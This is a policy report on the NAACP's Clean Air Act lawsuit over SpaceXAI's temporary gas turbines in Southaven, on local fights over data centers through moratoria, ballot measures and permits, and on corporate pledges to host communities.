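In January 2026 the EPA issued new emission standards for combustion turbines, including a limit for temporary ones. This made the exemption harder to defend, because a temporary turbine that has to meet a standard for stationary equipment can hardly count as a mobile source. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, includes thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines operating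 nearly two weeks later. The NAACP's argument doesn't depend on the new rule, though, since the older standards already covered turbines on trailers.

### From Memphis to Southaven

SpaceXAI had already run turbines without permits in Memphis. It had 35 at Colossus 1, near the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown, before the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. That month, its affiliate MZX Tech bought the Southaven site, about a mile from Colossus 2. The site is in Mississippi, so a different regulator was responsible for the turbines, although much of the exhaust drifts back into Tennessee.

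The number of turbines at Southaven kept growing as the legal objections mounted:

| Date | Temporary turbines on site | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0 | Mississippi exempts the turbines |
| End of August 2025 | 18 | |
| December 2025 | 27 | |
| January 2026 | 27 | The EPA issues its turbine rule |
| February 2026 | 27 | The NAACP gives notice that it will sue |
| March 2026 | 27 | Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines |
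| April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case |
| July 2026 | 69 | SpaceXAI agrees to remove all of them |

The count of 57 comes from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The final figure of 69 is one more than the 68 turbines Qiang and colleagues counted for their satellite study.

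MZX Tech applied for a permit for the permanent plant on August 22, 2025, and revised its application in January. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that the state permit board approved it on March 10, 2026. The process took less than seven months, so the exemption let SpaceXAI run turbines several months before it had a permit, mostly without the controls a permit might have required.

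The permanent turbines could emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year, about a quarter of what the first 27 temporary ones could emit. But MZX Tech's own modeling found that the plant's effect on air quality would exceed "significant impact levels" up to 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide whether a plant's pollution needs closer review, so exceeding one doesn't mean the air would violate legal limits. The permanent plant could also emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to the permit application cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February to oppose the plant, but the seven-member board approved it unanimously.

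The March permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines. Under an agreed order with the state dated July 30, SpaceXAI must remove all 69 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026). Removal was due to begin in August 2026 and finish by July 2027 (Begeek, *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027*, 2026). The state and the company amended the order in September.

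Even under Mississippi's interpretation, some turbines may have stayed too long. The first 18 had been on site for a year by the end of August 2026, so any that stayed into the autumn exceeded the 12 months in the state's letter. The site as a whole will have run on temporary turbines for nearly two years.

The same regulator has been stricter about water. It says SpaceXAI could owe up to $6.1 million for alleged water permit violations at Southaven (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

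### Potential and actual emissions

News reports about the case often give the NAACP's figures as the amount of pollution the turbines emit. They are estimates of what the turbines could emit, and they rose as the company added more. The scientific estimates try to measure what actually came out. These are the figures in US tons, which are about 10% smaller than metric tons:

| | Tons of NOx a year | Type of figure |
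|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines | 1,733 | Potential |
| 33 temporary turbines | 2,508 | Potential |
| Later allegation in the case | Over 5,000 | Potential |
| 41 permanent turbines | Almost 425 | Potential, with controls |
| Qiang and colleagues, from running records and turbine data | About 2,100 | Estimated actual, at the June 2026 rate |
| Gauld and colleagues, from the satellite plume | About 8,400 | Estimated actual, at the average rate since February 2026 |

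Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the figure of over 5,000 tons without making clear that it refers to potential emissions. Actual emissions should normally be lower than potential emissions, because turbines stop for maintenance and don't always run at full power. The lower scientific estimate fits that pattern, but the higher one is well above even the largest potential figure.

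The difference matters a lot for health but has little effect on whether SpaceXAI needed a permit. The permit requirement depends on potential emissions, and every figure for the temporary turbines is at least six times the 250-ton threshold.

### NAACP v. xAI

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue to enforce it, in what is called a citizen suit. They must first notify the alleged violator, the state and the EPA, then wait 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and the authorities time to act. The government can block a citizen suit by bringing its own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently. Otherwise the suit can go ahead, and the government may join it.

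The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sent their notice on February 13, 2026, and filed suit in federal court in northern Mississippi 60 days later, on April 14. SpaceXAI added six turbines in the meantime.

The NAACP claims that the defendants, xAI and MZX Tech, built the plant without the construction permit that any new stationary source needs or the stricter permit for a major source. It asks the court to declare that they broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, require the best available controls and impose penalties.

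To sue on its members' behalf, the NAACP has to show that the plant harms at least one of them. One member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night because of the turbines. A couple who live five and a half miles away say they use their garden less and invite family over less often, partly because one of them has been in the hospital with breathing problems. Federal courts have accepted exposure to illegal pollution, and reasonable changes in how people live because of it, as enough injury to sue, so these members don't have to prove that the turbines made them ill.

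On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. To get one, the NAACP has to show that it will probably win, that its members would otherwise suffer harm a court couldn't repair later, that this harm outweighs any harm the order would cause SpaceXAI, and that the order would serve the public interest.

The penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). One violation lasting a year could bring a penalty of up to $45 million. That is slightly more than Anthropic pays SpaceX for a day of computing, and less than half of the $97 million it would have cost to install selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on 29 of the turbines. If the court treated each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would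 be about $1.2 billion a year. Judges can impose much less, and under the Clean Air Act they must consider how serious the violation was, how much the company saved by not complying, and whether it tried to comply in good faith.

Almost none of the penalties would go to the neighbors. In a citizen suit, penalties go to the US Treasury, but a judge can direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment. An order to stop the turbines or cut their emissions would help people in Southaven far more.

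SpaceXAI asked the court to dismiss the case on June 15. It argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that the turbines were mobile sources, that it had relied on the state's letter, and that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional.

The letter is the strongest part of this defense, because SpaceXAI asked the responsible regulator before it built the plant, and the regulator said it didn't need a permit. Businesses have to be able to rely on official answers to some extent. But even without a permit requirement, the company could have installed SCR on all the turbines. The defense is also weaker for the 42 turbines that SpaceXAI added after mid-February 2026, when it already had both the EPA's new rule and the NAACP's notice.

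### The government's attempt to end the case

On the same day, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. Its motion, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), mainly addresses who may enforce the Act, not whether the turbines needed permits. The department couldn't easily have defended the exemption, since the EPA had issued its turbine rule only five months earlier.

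The department first cites the Act, which lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time." It claims this includes a right to end the suit, because the government has priority over private parties in deciding when to enforce the law. It also relies on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. In the department's view, the NAACP is doing the government's job by seeking penalties payable to the Treasury, so the government must be able to stop it.

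This argument has some merit. Prosecutors and agencies often decline to bring cases for good reasons, and voters can hold the president responsible for those decisions but have no such power over the NAACP. But the wording of the law weakens the department's case. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, expressly lets the government dismiss private suits brought on its behalf. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene but doesn't mention dismissal. Citizen suits are also most useful when regulators choose not to act, and they would lose that use if the government could end any suit it disliked.

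The department also argued on national security grounds, saying the NAACP was threatening the power supply for AI that supports military operations. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, backed the request, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also urged the court to dismiss the case. In October, SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told an appeals court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict," according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

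If that is true, a sudden shutdown could do serious harm, and a judge should consider that when choosing a remedy. But it doesn't justify dismissing the case. The court could impose penalties or require SCR in stages without cutting off the military's access to Grok. SpaceX also rents computing at Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so the military can't need all of the plant's power.

### The October rulings

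On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the EPA's administrator join the case but held that the Act doesn't give the government power to dismiss it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

The government had already appealed. On September 18 it told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, that Judge Brown's delay in ruling amounted to a refusal. SpaceXAI supported the government's request to pause the case. The Fifth Circuit denied the request, and Brown called the appeal premature because she hadn't yet ruled.

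The judge gave the government until October 23 to file a formal claim if it wanted to take part in the suit. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government used its claim to ask her to declare that the suit can't continue over its objection. She had rejected much the same argument four days earlier, so the government was probably preparing for another appeal.

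On October 30 Brown denied SpaceXAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Act and that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She found that the state had "fairly notified" SpaceXAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but that this view doesn't bind a federal court. She based her own conclusion on the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts.

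Brown also rejected SpaceXAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they take executive power away from the president and give government authority to private groups. She reasoned that people who bring these suits act in their own name and seek penalties for harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." If a higher court disagreed, private groups could lose much of their power to enforce the Clean Air Act, and perhaps other environmental laws with similar provisions.

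Neither ruling decides whether SpaceXAI is liable. When a company asks for a case to be dismissed this early, the judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then allow them to win. The NAACP still has to prove how many turbines ran, for how long, how much they could emit and who operated them, though much of that is already in the state's records. The main legal question was whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile, and SpaceXAI has lost on that question in this court. Unless an appeals court disagrees, the company will probably have to argue mostly about the remedy.

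### The injunction and the permanent plant

Neither October ruling decided the NAACP's request for an injunction. The October 30 ruling should help the NAACP show that it will probably win the case, but the NAACP must still persuade the judge on the other requirements for an injunction, including the public interest, where the military's use of Grok matters most. Delay helps SpaceXAI because the turbines are due to be removed by July 2027, and an order shortly before then would prevent little pollution.

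Removing the turbines wouldn't necessarily end the case. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a polluter's decision to comply after being sued doesn't automatically end a claim for penalties, because penalties can deter future violations. That could matter here because the NAACP alleges that SpaceXAI also ran turbines without permits in Memphis before it came to Southaven.

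In a separate dispute over the 41 permanent turbines, the NAACP and two local groups, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition, challenged the March permit before the state permit board on April 9, 2026 (NAACP, 2026). The board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceXAI can therefore replace the temporary turbines with a permitted gas plant.

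## How do communities contest data centers, and how often do they succeed?

Opponents of data centers won nearly every local ballot measure on November 3, 2026. A week later, Mississippi's permit board upheld SpaceXAI's permit for 41 gas turbines in Southaven, although every speaker at the public hearing had opposed it. Much of the difference arises because voters can reject a data center for any reason, while a permit board has to consider whether the plant meets legal limits.

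### Where opponents can stop a project

A large data center usually needs several approvals, and each gives opponents a chance to stop or delay it:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Elected council or county board | Almost anything about how people should use the land |
| Special-use permit | Council or zoning board | Whether evidence about the site meets conditions in the zoning code |
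| Air permit | State or local regulator | Emissions from equipment on the site |
| Water supply | Utility, council or state agency | Capacity and water rights |
| Power supply | Utility and its regulator | Capacity, reliability and who pays |
| Referendum | Voters | Anything |
| Lawsuit | Judge | Whether officials and companies followed the law |

Rules vary by state, and some projects skip the most political step, a rezoning vote. If a site already has the right zoning, the developer can often build "by right," meaning that officials must approve any plan that complies with the code. SpaceXAI put Colossus 1 in a vacant Memphis factory on industrial land. "The only thing that we can do is land use," council member Rhonda Logan said in October, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, but the council had no land-use decision left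 to make for Colossus 1. Prince William County, Virginia, voted unanimously in September 2026 to end by-right approvals for data centers, as Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

### Why health arguments rarely decide a zoning case

Protecting public health is a traditional purpose of zoning, so a council can consider it in a rezoning. But the council often has little information about the project's health effects. The developer may not have named a tenant or chosen generators, and the air regulator will set limits on the generators later. Most of the pollution comes from power plants in other counties or states, outside the council's control.

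The air regulator can't fill this gap, because its permit covers only the equipment on the site, and the regulator generally has to issue the permit if that equipment meets the limits.

An opponent of the Digital Gateway, a data center complex planned in Prince William County, estimated that it would need 3 to 6 gigawatts. At 3 gigawatts and 55% average use, it would consume about 14.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Based on Muller's national estimates of $18 to $43 of air pollution damage per megawatt-hour, it would cause roughly $260 million to $620 million of damage a year. The true figure would depend on which power plants increased their output to meet the demand, but the officials who voted on the rezoning did not have to estimate it.

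A special-use permit can be even harder to fight on health grounds, because in many states the hearing works somewhat like a trial. Under North Carolina law, for example, a neighbor's opinion doesn't count as evidence that a project would lower property values or make traffic more dangerous, and other technical questions also require expert testimony. A parent can describe a child's asthma, but would probably need an expert to link it to a proposed generator.

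Neighbors who go to court must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. In a 2013 dispute over a sand and gravel mine, Virginia's Supreme Court dismissed a suit in which one neighbor said the project's air pollution would endanger an asthmatic child. Lower courts then turned away many similar challenges until the Supreme Court took a more generous view of standing in 2022, according to The Land Lawyers (2022), a site run by Virginia land-use attorneys. Neighbors who have standing must still show that officials broke the law.

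### Nearly 500 local pauses and bans

Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported in October that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned data centers or passed a moratorium, which temporarily halts new approvals. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 38,700 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, though most of the rest have probably never received a proposal.

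The total counts governments, not canceled projects, and it treats a short pause the same as a permanent ban. Cleveland approved a three-month pause in July, with an option to extend it for another three months, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). According to the City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Knoxville had no proposals pending when it stopped permits for a year, and it did so because its zoning code didn't define data centers.

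Many moratoria are probably precautionary, like Knoxville's. Thomae (2026) reports in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that dozens of North Carolina governments passed them within six months, while developers had announced only a little over 20 new projects in the state since the start of 2025.

Moratoriums also tend to exempt the projects that prompted them. Indianapolis halted approvals through 2027, but three data centers already approved by the city can go ahead, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Tulsa's pause exempts the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major project then in the county's pipeline, according to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*.

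Nashville went much further. Its council passed a pause that stopped a data center near the zoo. The council also agreed to seize the land through eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use in return for payment. The developer, a subsidiary of DC BLOX, sued in federal court. A judge dismissed the suit, but the company said it would file an amended complaint.

Some councils reject a pause. Cheyenne, Wyoming, voted down a 12-month moratorium 8 to 1, according to KGAB's *Cheyenne City Council Votes Against Data Center Moratorium*. In Charlotte, the mayor broke a tie to defeat a motion that could have sped up a moratorium, according to Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor’s Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*. Data center opponents kept knocking on doors, petitioning and demonstrating, and in June the council unanimously approved a 150-day pause.

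Counting moratoria misses some community victories. In October, Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, after residents and elected officials fought them (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). In Lansing, Michigan, the developer Deep Green withdrew its proposal in April, three months before the city passed a 182-day moratorium. Calculating a true success rate would require a list of every proposed data center, including those nobody opposed, and the outcome of each.

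### State pauses and the November vote

State legislatures have been more cautious. At least 15 states have considered restrictions or pauses on data centers, and about half of the proposals have failed, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by Scientific American. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium in spring 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

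On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on data center permits. The order stops permits for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect the environment, the grid and electricity customers. In *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, Jackson and Bernard (2026) identify 17 guides to data center policy from governments, researchers and advocacy groups that officials can build on.

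On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only the one in Harwood, North Dakota. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77% of voters voted against data centers and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

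Mahoney links to Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which classifies every answer as "restrict" or "allow" because a yes vote blocks data centers in some towns and permits them in others. The tracker includes bans, megawatt limits, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. Mahoney writes that voters in all the other places banned data centers or halted planned ones, but that probably overstates the legal effect, since advisory votes aren't binding.

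The 77% figure also doesn't reliably reflect national opinion, because measures usually reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organized. But it does show that opposition goes well beyond the people who attend council meetings.

### Memphis: a tie and a shorter pause

A proposed Memphis moratorium would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centers, according to the Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (2026). SpaceXAI had been building in the city for two years when the council took up the proposal in August. Wittenberg reports in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (2026) that the sponsor acted after learning on social media about a fourth data center.

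Supporters talked about health, but mostly in general terms. Johnathan Isom, who cofounded a local service group, asked the council to consider "our air, our water, our electricity" and to give the city time to study the risks. In a commentary for the news site MLK50, *The Memphis data center moratorium is about putting people first, not corporations*, Scott (2026) began with a visit to a young cousin in the hospital during a heat wave, but one illness can't show how a data center affected the air. There was better evidence, including the satellite finding that NO2 had risen over neighborhoods near the Southaven turbines, but it concerned machines that the Memphis council didn't regulate.

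Council member J.B. Smiley Jr. pointed out that Memphis had no data center rules on noise or on distance from schools and neighborhoods, the Memphis Flyer reports. Janika White, also on the council, wanted to know whether a moratorium would expose the city to lawsuits. In early October, a meeting on the proposal led to protests, calls to police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026) in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*.

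On October 20 the 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7–5 for a 135-day pause, which gives the city until early March 2027 to review its zoning and other rules.

Even the longer version would have left Colossus 1 and 2 running. It also couldn't have applied to the Southaven turbines, which are in Mississippi, although two-thirds of the people living in their NO2 hotspot are in Tennessee.

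### Digital Gateway: a newspaper notice

The Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. Its developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, planned about 22 million square feet of data centers. The county board approved the rezonings 4 to 3 in December 2023 after a 27-hour hearing, according to Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*.

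Opponents objected to noise, water use, strain on the grid and damage to a historic landscape, according to States Newsroom's *Va. Court of Appeals stops major data center development* (2026). The most specific health evidence concerned noise. In an earlier case over the county's plan for the area, landowners cited modeling that predicted noise above 75 decibels at their homes, similar to standing 50 feet from a busy highway, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors* (2025). That is far above the 40 to 59 decibels measured in neighborhoods near other data centers, so the prediction would have deserved close scrutiny if the case had depended on it.

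On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals threw out the Digital Gateway rezonings because the county hadn't advertised the hearing properly. According to *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Williams Mullen, the county didn't leave the six days that state law required between its two newspaper notices, held the hearing too soon after the second notice, and hadn't made the proposed ordinances available to the public when the notices ran.

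The county and the developers argued that the plaintiffs knew about the hearing because they had attended it. The court replied that public notices protect the whole community, so the failure to inform everyone else wasn't excused even though some people attended.

Evidence of harm mattered only in deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue. For each of the three rezonings, at least one plaintiff had to live close by and face a harm different from the general public's. The court accepted noise, light, traffic, lost views, effects on water and wells, and lower property values. Williams Mullen's list of these harms doesn't include air pollution.

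After the ruling, the county could have advertised properly and voted again, which would have been easier because the legislature had already dropped the six-day rule. But voters had replaced board members who supported the project. The county and Compass withdrew from the appeals in April. QTS withdrew on July 2, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation credits public opposition, and officials' respect for it, with ending the project, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

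The notice error seems to have given opponents time, and the change of board seems to have made the delay permanent. WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reports that five days after QTS withdrew, the same county's board unanimously rejected a plan change for another data center site of nearly 2,000 acres.

### Southaven: a permit despite the opposition

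Scientific American cites local reports that nobody from Mississippi's permit board attended the public hearing on the Southaven plant and that nobody from the company spoke. Board members could still read the comments afterward, but residents had reason to doubt that their testimony would matter.

Opponents had a stronger health argument here than in Memphis or Prince William County, because the plant would burn gas close to homes. A residents' coalition counted at least 10 schools and three daycares within two miles of the plant. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America had already warned that the turbines at Colossus 1 could add to health risks in a region where asthma is a serious problem.

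The board approved the permit because it accepted that the plant could operate within legal limits. Evidence that residents would breathe more pollution wasn't enough to refute that. To win, opponents would have needed to show an error in the company's modeling, a missing pollution control or a likely violation of an air quality standard. They may still get a court to review the decision, but it would probably focus on the same questions.

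Drawing on the dispute, Southaven alderman William Jerome advises other towns to check their zoning before inviting companies in and to build data centers far from homes. Objections to a location are most likely to succeed at the zoning stage, before an air regulator considers how much the plant may emit.

### Ireland's restriction on grid connections

Ireland has restricted data centers mainly because its grid was running short of capacity. In 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies that when reviewing a data center's connection request, they should consider whether the local grid had room, whether the site could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand in a shortage. EirGrid, which operates the transmission grid, then signaled that new connections around Dublin were unlikely before 2028. By 2024 data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity, according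 to its Central Statistics Office.

A December 2025 policy allows new data centers to connect to the grid again, with conditions. Each must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its full demand. Over time, it must also get 80% of its electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland.

A grid operator can restrict data centers across a whole region without waiting for each town to organize. It can also refuse a connection for a reason that is easy to measure. But a rule designed to protect the grid may do little for respiratory health. If data center operators comply by using gas engines, some of the exhaust will come from the data center instead of a distant power plant.

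### What people object to

Electricity bills seem to be voters' main concern. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs alongside land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Ballot results can't confirm this ranking because they don't show why people voted as they did.

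Council debates put more weight on noise and water. Here are the main objections or official reasons in seven places:

| | Electricity or grid | Water | Noise | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William County | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Memphis | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Southaven | | | Yes | Yes |
| Charlotte | Yes | | Yes | |
| Knoxville | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Tulsa | | | Yes | |
| Jackson, Mississippi | Yes | Yes | | |

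Air pollution has the best-supported estimates of deaths, but it is one of the least common main complaints in these seven places, prominent only in the two cities near SpaceXAI's turbines. People notice exhaust from turbines down the street, but those downwind of a distant power plant may not know the data center exists. Seven places are too few for a reliable ranking, and a blank means only that the objection wasn't prominent.

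Communities also object to data centers over land use and jobs. In Prince William County, historic preservation groups and rural residents opposed the Digital Gateway because of its location, so cleaner generators wouldn't have changed their minds. In Tulsa, speakers complained that data centers create few long-term jobs.

Distrust of AI is harder to separate from distrust of the companies. Taylor Logsdon, who helped form the Southaven coalition, says she isn't against AI, and her family used to admire Elon Musk. Her neighbor Krystal Polk says representatives of the Tennessee Valley Authority visited several times before the agency built a gas plant nearby, but no one from SpaceXAI ever came to the door.

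### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal the company's name or plans. Jerome signed his first a few days before SpaceXAI's Southaven project became public. It barred him from discussing the project until the company announced it.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A landowner who learns that a trillion-dollar company wants to buy will raise the price, and a competitor who learns of the project might try to secure the same power supply. Towns also keep factory and warehouse projects confidential while they compete for them.

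An official who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can't ask constituents what they think of the project or have an independent engineer check the company's claims about noise. Meanwhile, the developer can buy land, negotiate with the utility and prepare its application. When neighbors hear about the project, they may have a few weeks to find a lawyer and an acoustics expert. Some find out even later. Dana Alhasan, who knocked on doors for the Charlotte campaign, told Thomae that many residents near one data center under construction didn't know about it.

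Officials may also not realize that an application is for a data center. Jackson and Bernard summarize a list of signs published by Cuyahoga County, Ohio. The signs include vague labels such as "light industrial" or "technology park," an applicant that is a limited liability company, large parcels of land, and unusually high demand for power and water.

Confidentiality during land purchases needn't prevent a fair hearing, as long as it ends well before the first vote. Under Virginia's notice law, which works on a similar principle, the county could talk privately to developers for months but couldn't lawfully vote until the public had been able to read the proposed ordinances.

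### The supporters' case

The best argument for data centers is local tax revenue. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the Prince William County board when it approved the Digital Gateway, says the county budgeted about $65 million in revenue from data centers in fiscal 2020 and about $550 million for fiscal 2027. The county relies heavily on taxes on homes, so this money can pay for schools and police without raising homeowners' taxes. Data centers also add few children to the schools and few cars to the roads.

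Money from data centers could transform a smaller or poorer city. Southaven's mayor expects SpaceXAI's expansion to bring about $60 million to the city, the county and the schools, and the city's share could equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget in 2028. George Payne, an alderman who says AI scares him "to death," told Scientific American that any community would find it hard to turn down the money. In Jackson, council member Ashby Foote voted against a six-month moratorium and argued that data centers could fix the city's budget, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Nobody Wants This* (2026).

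Local revenue doesn't measure the benefit to the whole state, however, because a county can gain a lot while taxpayers elsewhere in the state help pay for it. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers costs the state nearly $2 billion a year. The state Senate's Democratic leaders tried to end the exemption in 2026, but Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats preferred to keep or reform it because of the jobs and investment.

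Construction supports many more jobs than operation. QTS said the Digital Gateway would have created thousands of jobs, and a representative of the pipe trades union UA Local 333 warned Lansing that a moratorium could hurt the economy, Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports. Electricians and pipefitters can earn good wages for years if a region keeps building. Southaven's mayor expects just over 100 permanent jobs from an investment of more than $20 billion, or roughly one for every $200 million.

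Supporters also argue that if computing power determines which country leads in AI, and the military depends on American models, a shortage of sites could harm everyone. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court in the NAACP's pollution case that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. A town that refuses a data center bears almost none of the national harm, so towns may refuse more data centers than is good for the country.

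By the same reasoning, a county may also approve more data centers than it would if it had to count everyone's health. Prince William County collects the taxes from its data centers, while much of the pollution from their electricity falls on people elsewhere. The national argument supports building enough capacity somewhere, but it doesn't show that any of it needs to be beside a battlefield or a school.

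### Where refused projects go

Supporters of data centers warn that refusing one only moves it, perhaps to a place with weaker rules. In Lansing, some residents worried that developers would choose other cities. There is some evidence that opposition moves projects. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, says that limited power and local opposition in Northern Virginia are shifting investment toward Texas and the Midwest. With both causes at work, his observation can't show how many projects moved because of opposition.

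After public pushback and the threat of a lawsuit in Memphis, dozens of temporary turbines disappeared from SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that similar turbines began to appear around the same time in Mississippi, which had exempted them from air permits.

A refusal can also lead a developer to improve a project without moving it. The developer of Project Blue in Tucson, for example, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water.

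Moving a data center can raise or lower the harm to health. A 300-megawatt site running at full power all year uses about 2.6 million megawatt-hours. At the regional damage rates that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use, its pollution would cost about $10 million a year in the least harmful region and $45 million in the most harmful. If a refusal in Virginia sends the site to a part of the Midwest where coal plants meet the extra demand, its pollution could kill more people than if Virginia had accepted it. The refusal saves lives if the site goes somewhere with cleaner power or the developer never builds it.

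There is too little evidence on displacement to say which of these happens most often. To find out, researchers would need to track developers' requests for land and power across several states and match each refused project to any replacement. That would be difficult because developers apply through shell companies and request power in several places at once.

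## What have companies promised host communities, and have they kept the promises?

Companies have responded to opposition to data centers with public promises, mostly about electricity bills. Few of these promises cover air pollution, and the most widely signed pledge encourages companies to supply their own power, which can increase air pollution nearby.

### Microsoft's five promises

In January, Microsoft made five promises to communities where it builds, owns and operates data centers, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). It said it would pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising residents' bills, replenish more water than it withdraws, create local jobs, pay its full share of local property tax, and fund AI training and nonprofits. It extended the plan to Canada in April with *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026).

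The water promises are the easiest to check. Microsoft aims to cut water use per unit of computing by 40% by 2030, but doesn't give a starting year. Its total water use could still rise even if it meets that target. Microsoft's electricity use grew 24% in its latest reported year, and three years of growth at that rate would outweigh a 40% cut. The company also promised to replenish water in the same districts it draws from, which is stricter than its worldwide replenishment target.

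Microsoft has partly kept its promise to publish water use for each US data center region. Its 2026 fact sheet lists annual water use for the places where it owns data centers, but not peak use.

Microsoft says it won't ask towns to lower their property tax rates. That promise doesn't rule out state sales tax exemptions, like the one that costs Virginia nearly $2 billion a year.

Microsoft argues that when tech companies are so profitable, asking the public to pay for AI's electricity is "both unfair and politically unrealistic." The same reasoning applies to illness from power plant exhaust, but Microsoft's plan includes no promise about air pollution or noise.

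### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary pledge for AI companies and data center operators. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to:

- "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and pay its full cost
- pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need
- negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power reserved for them even if they don't use it
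- hire and train local people
- make backup generators available, where possible, when the grid runs short

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4. The White House marked the signing with *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). In *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), President Trump wrote that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs.

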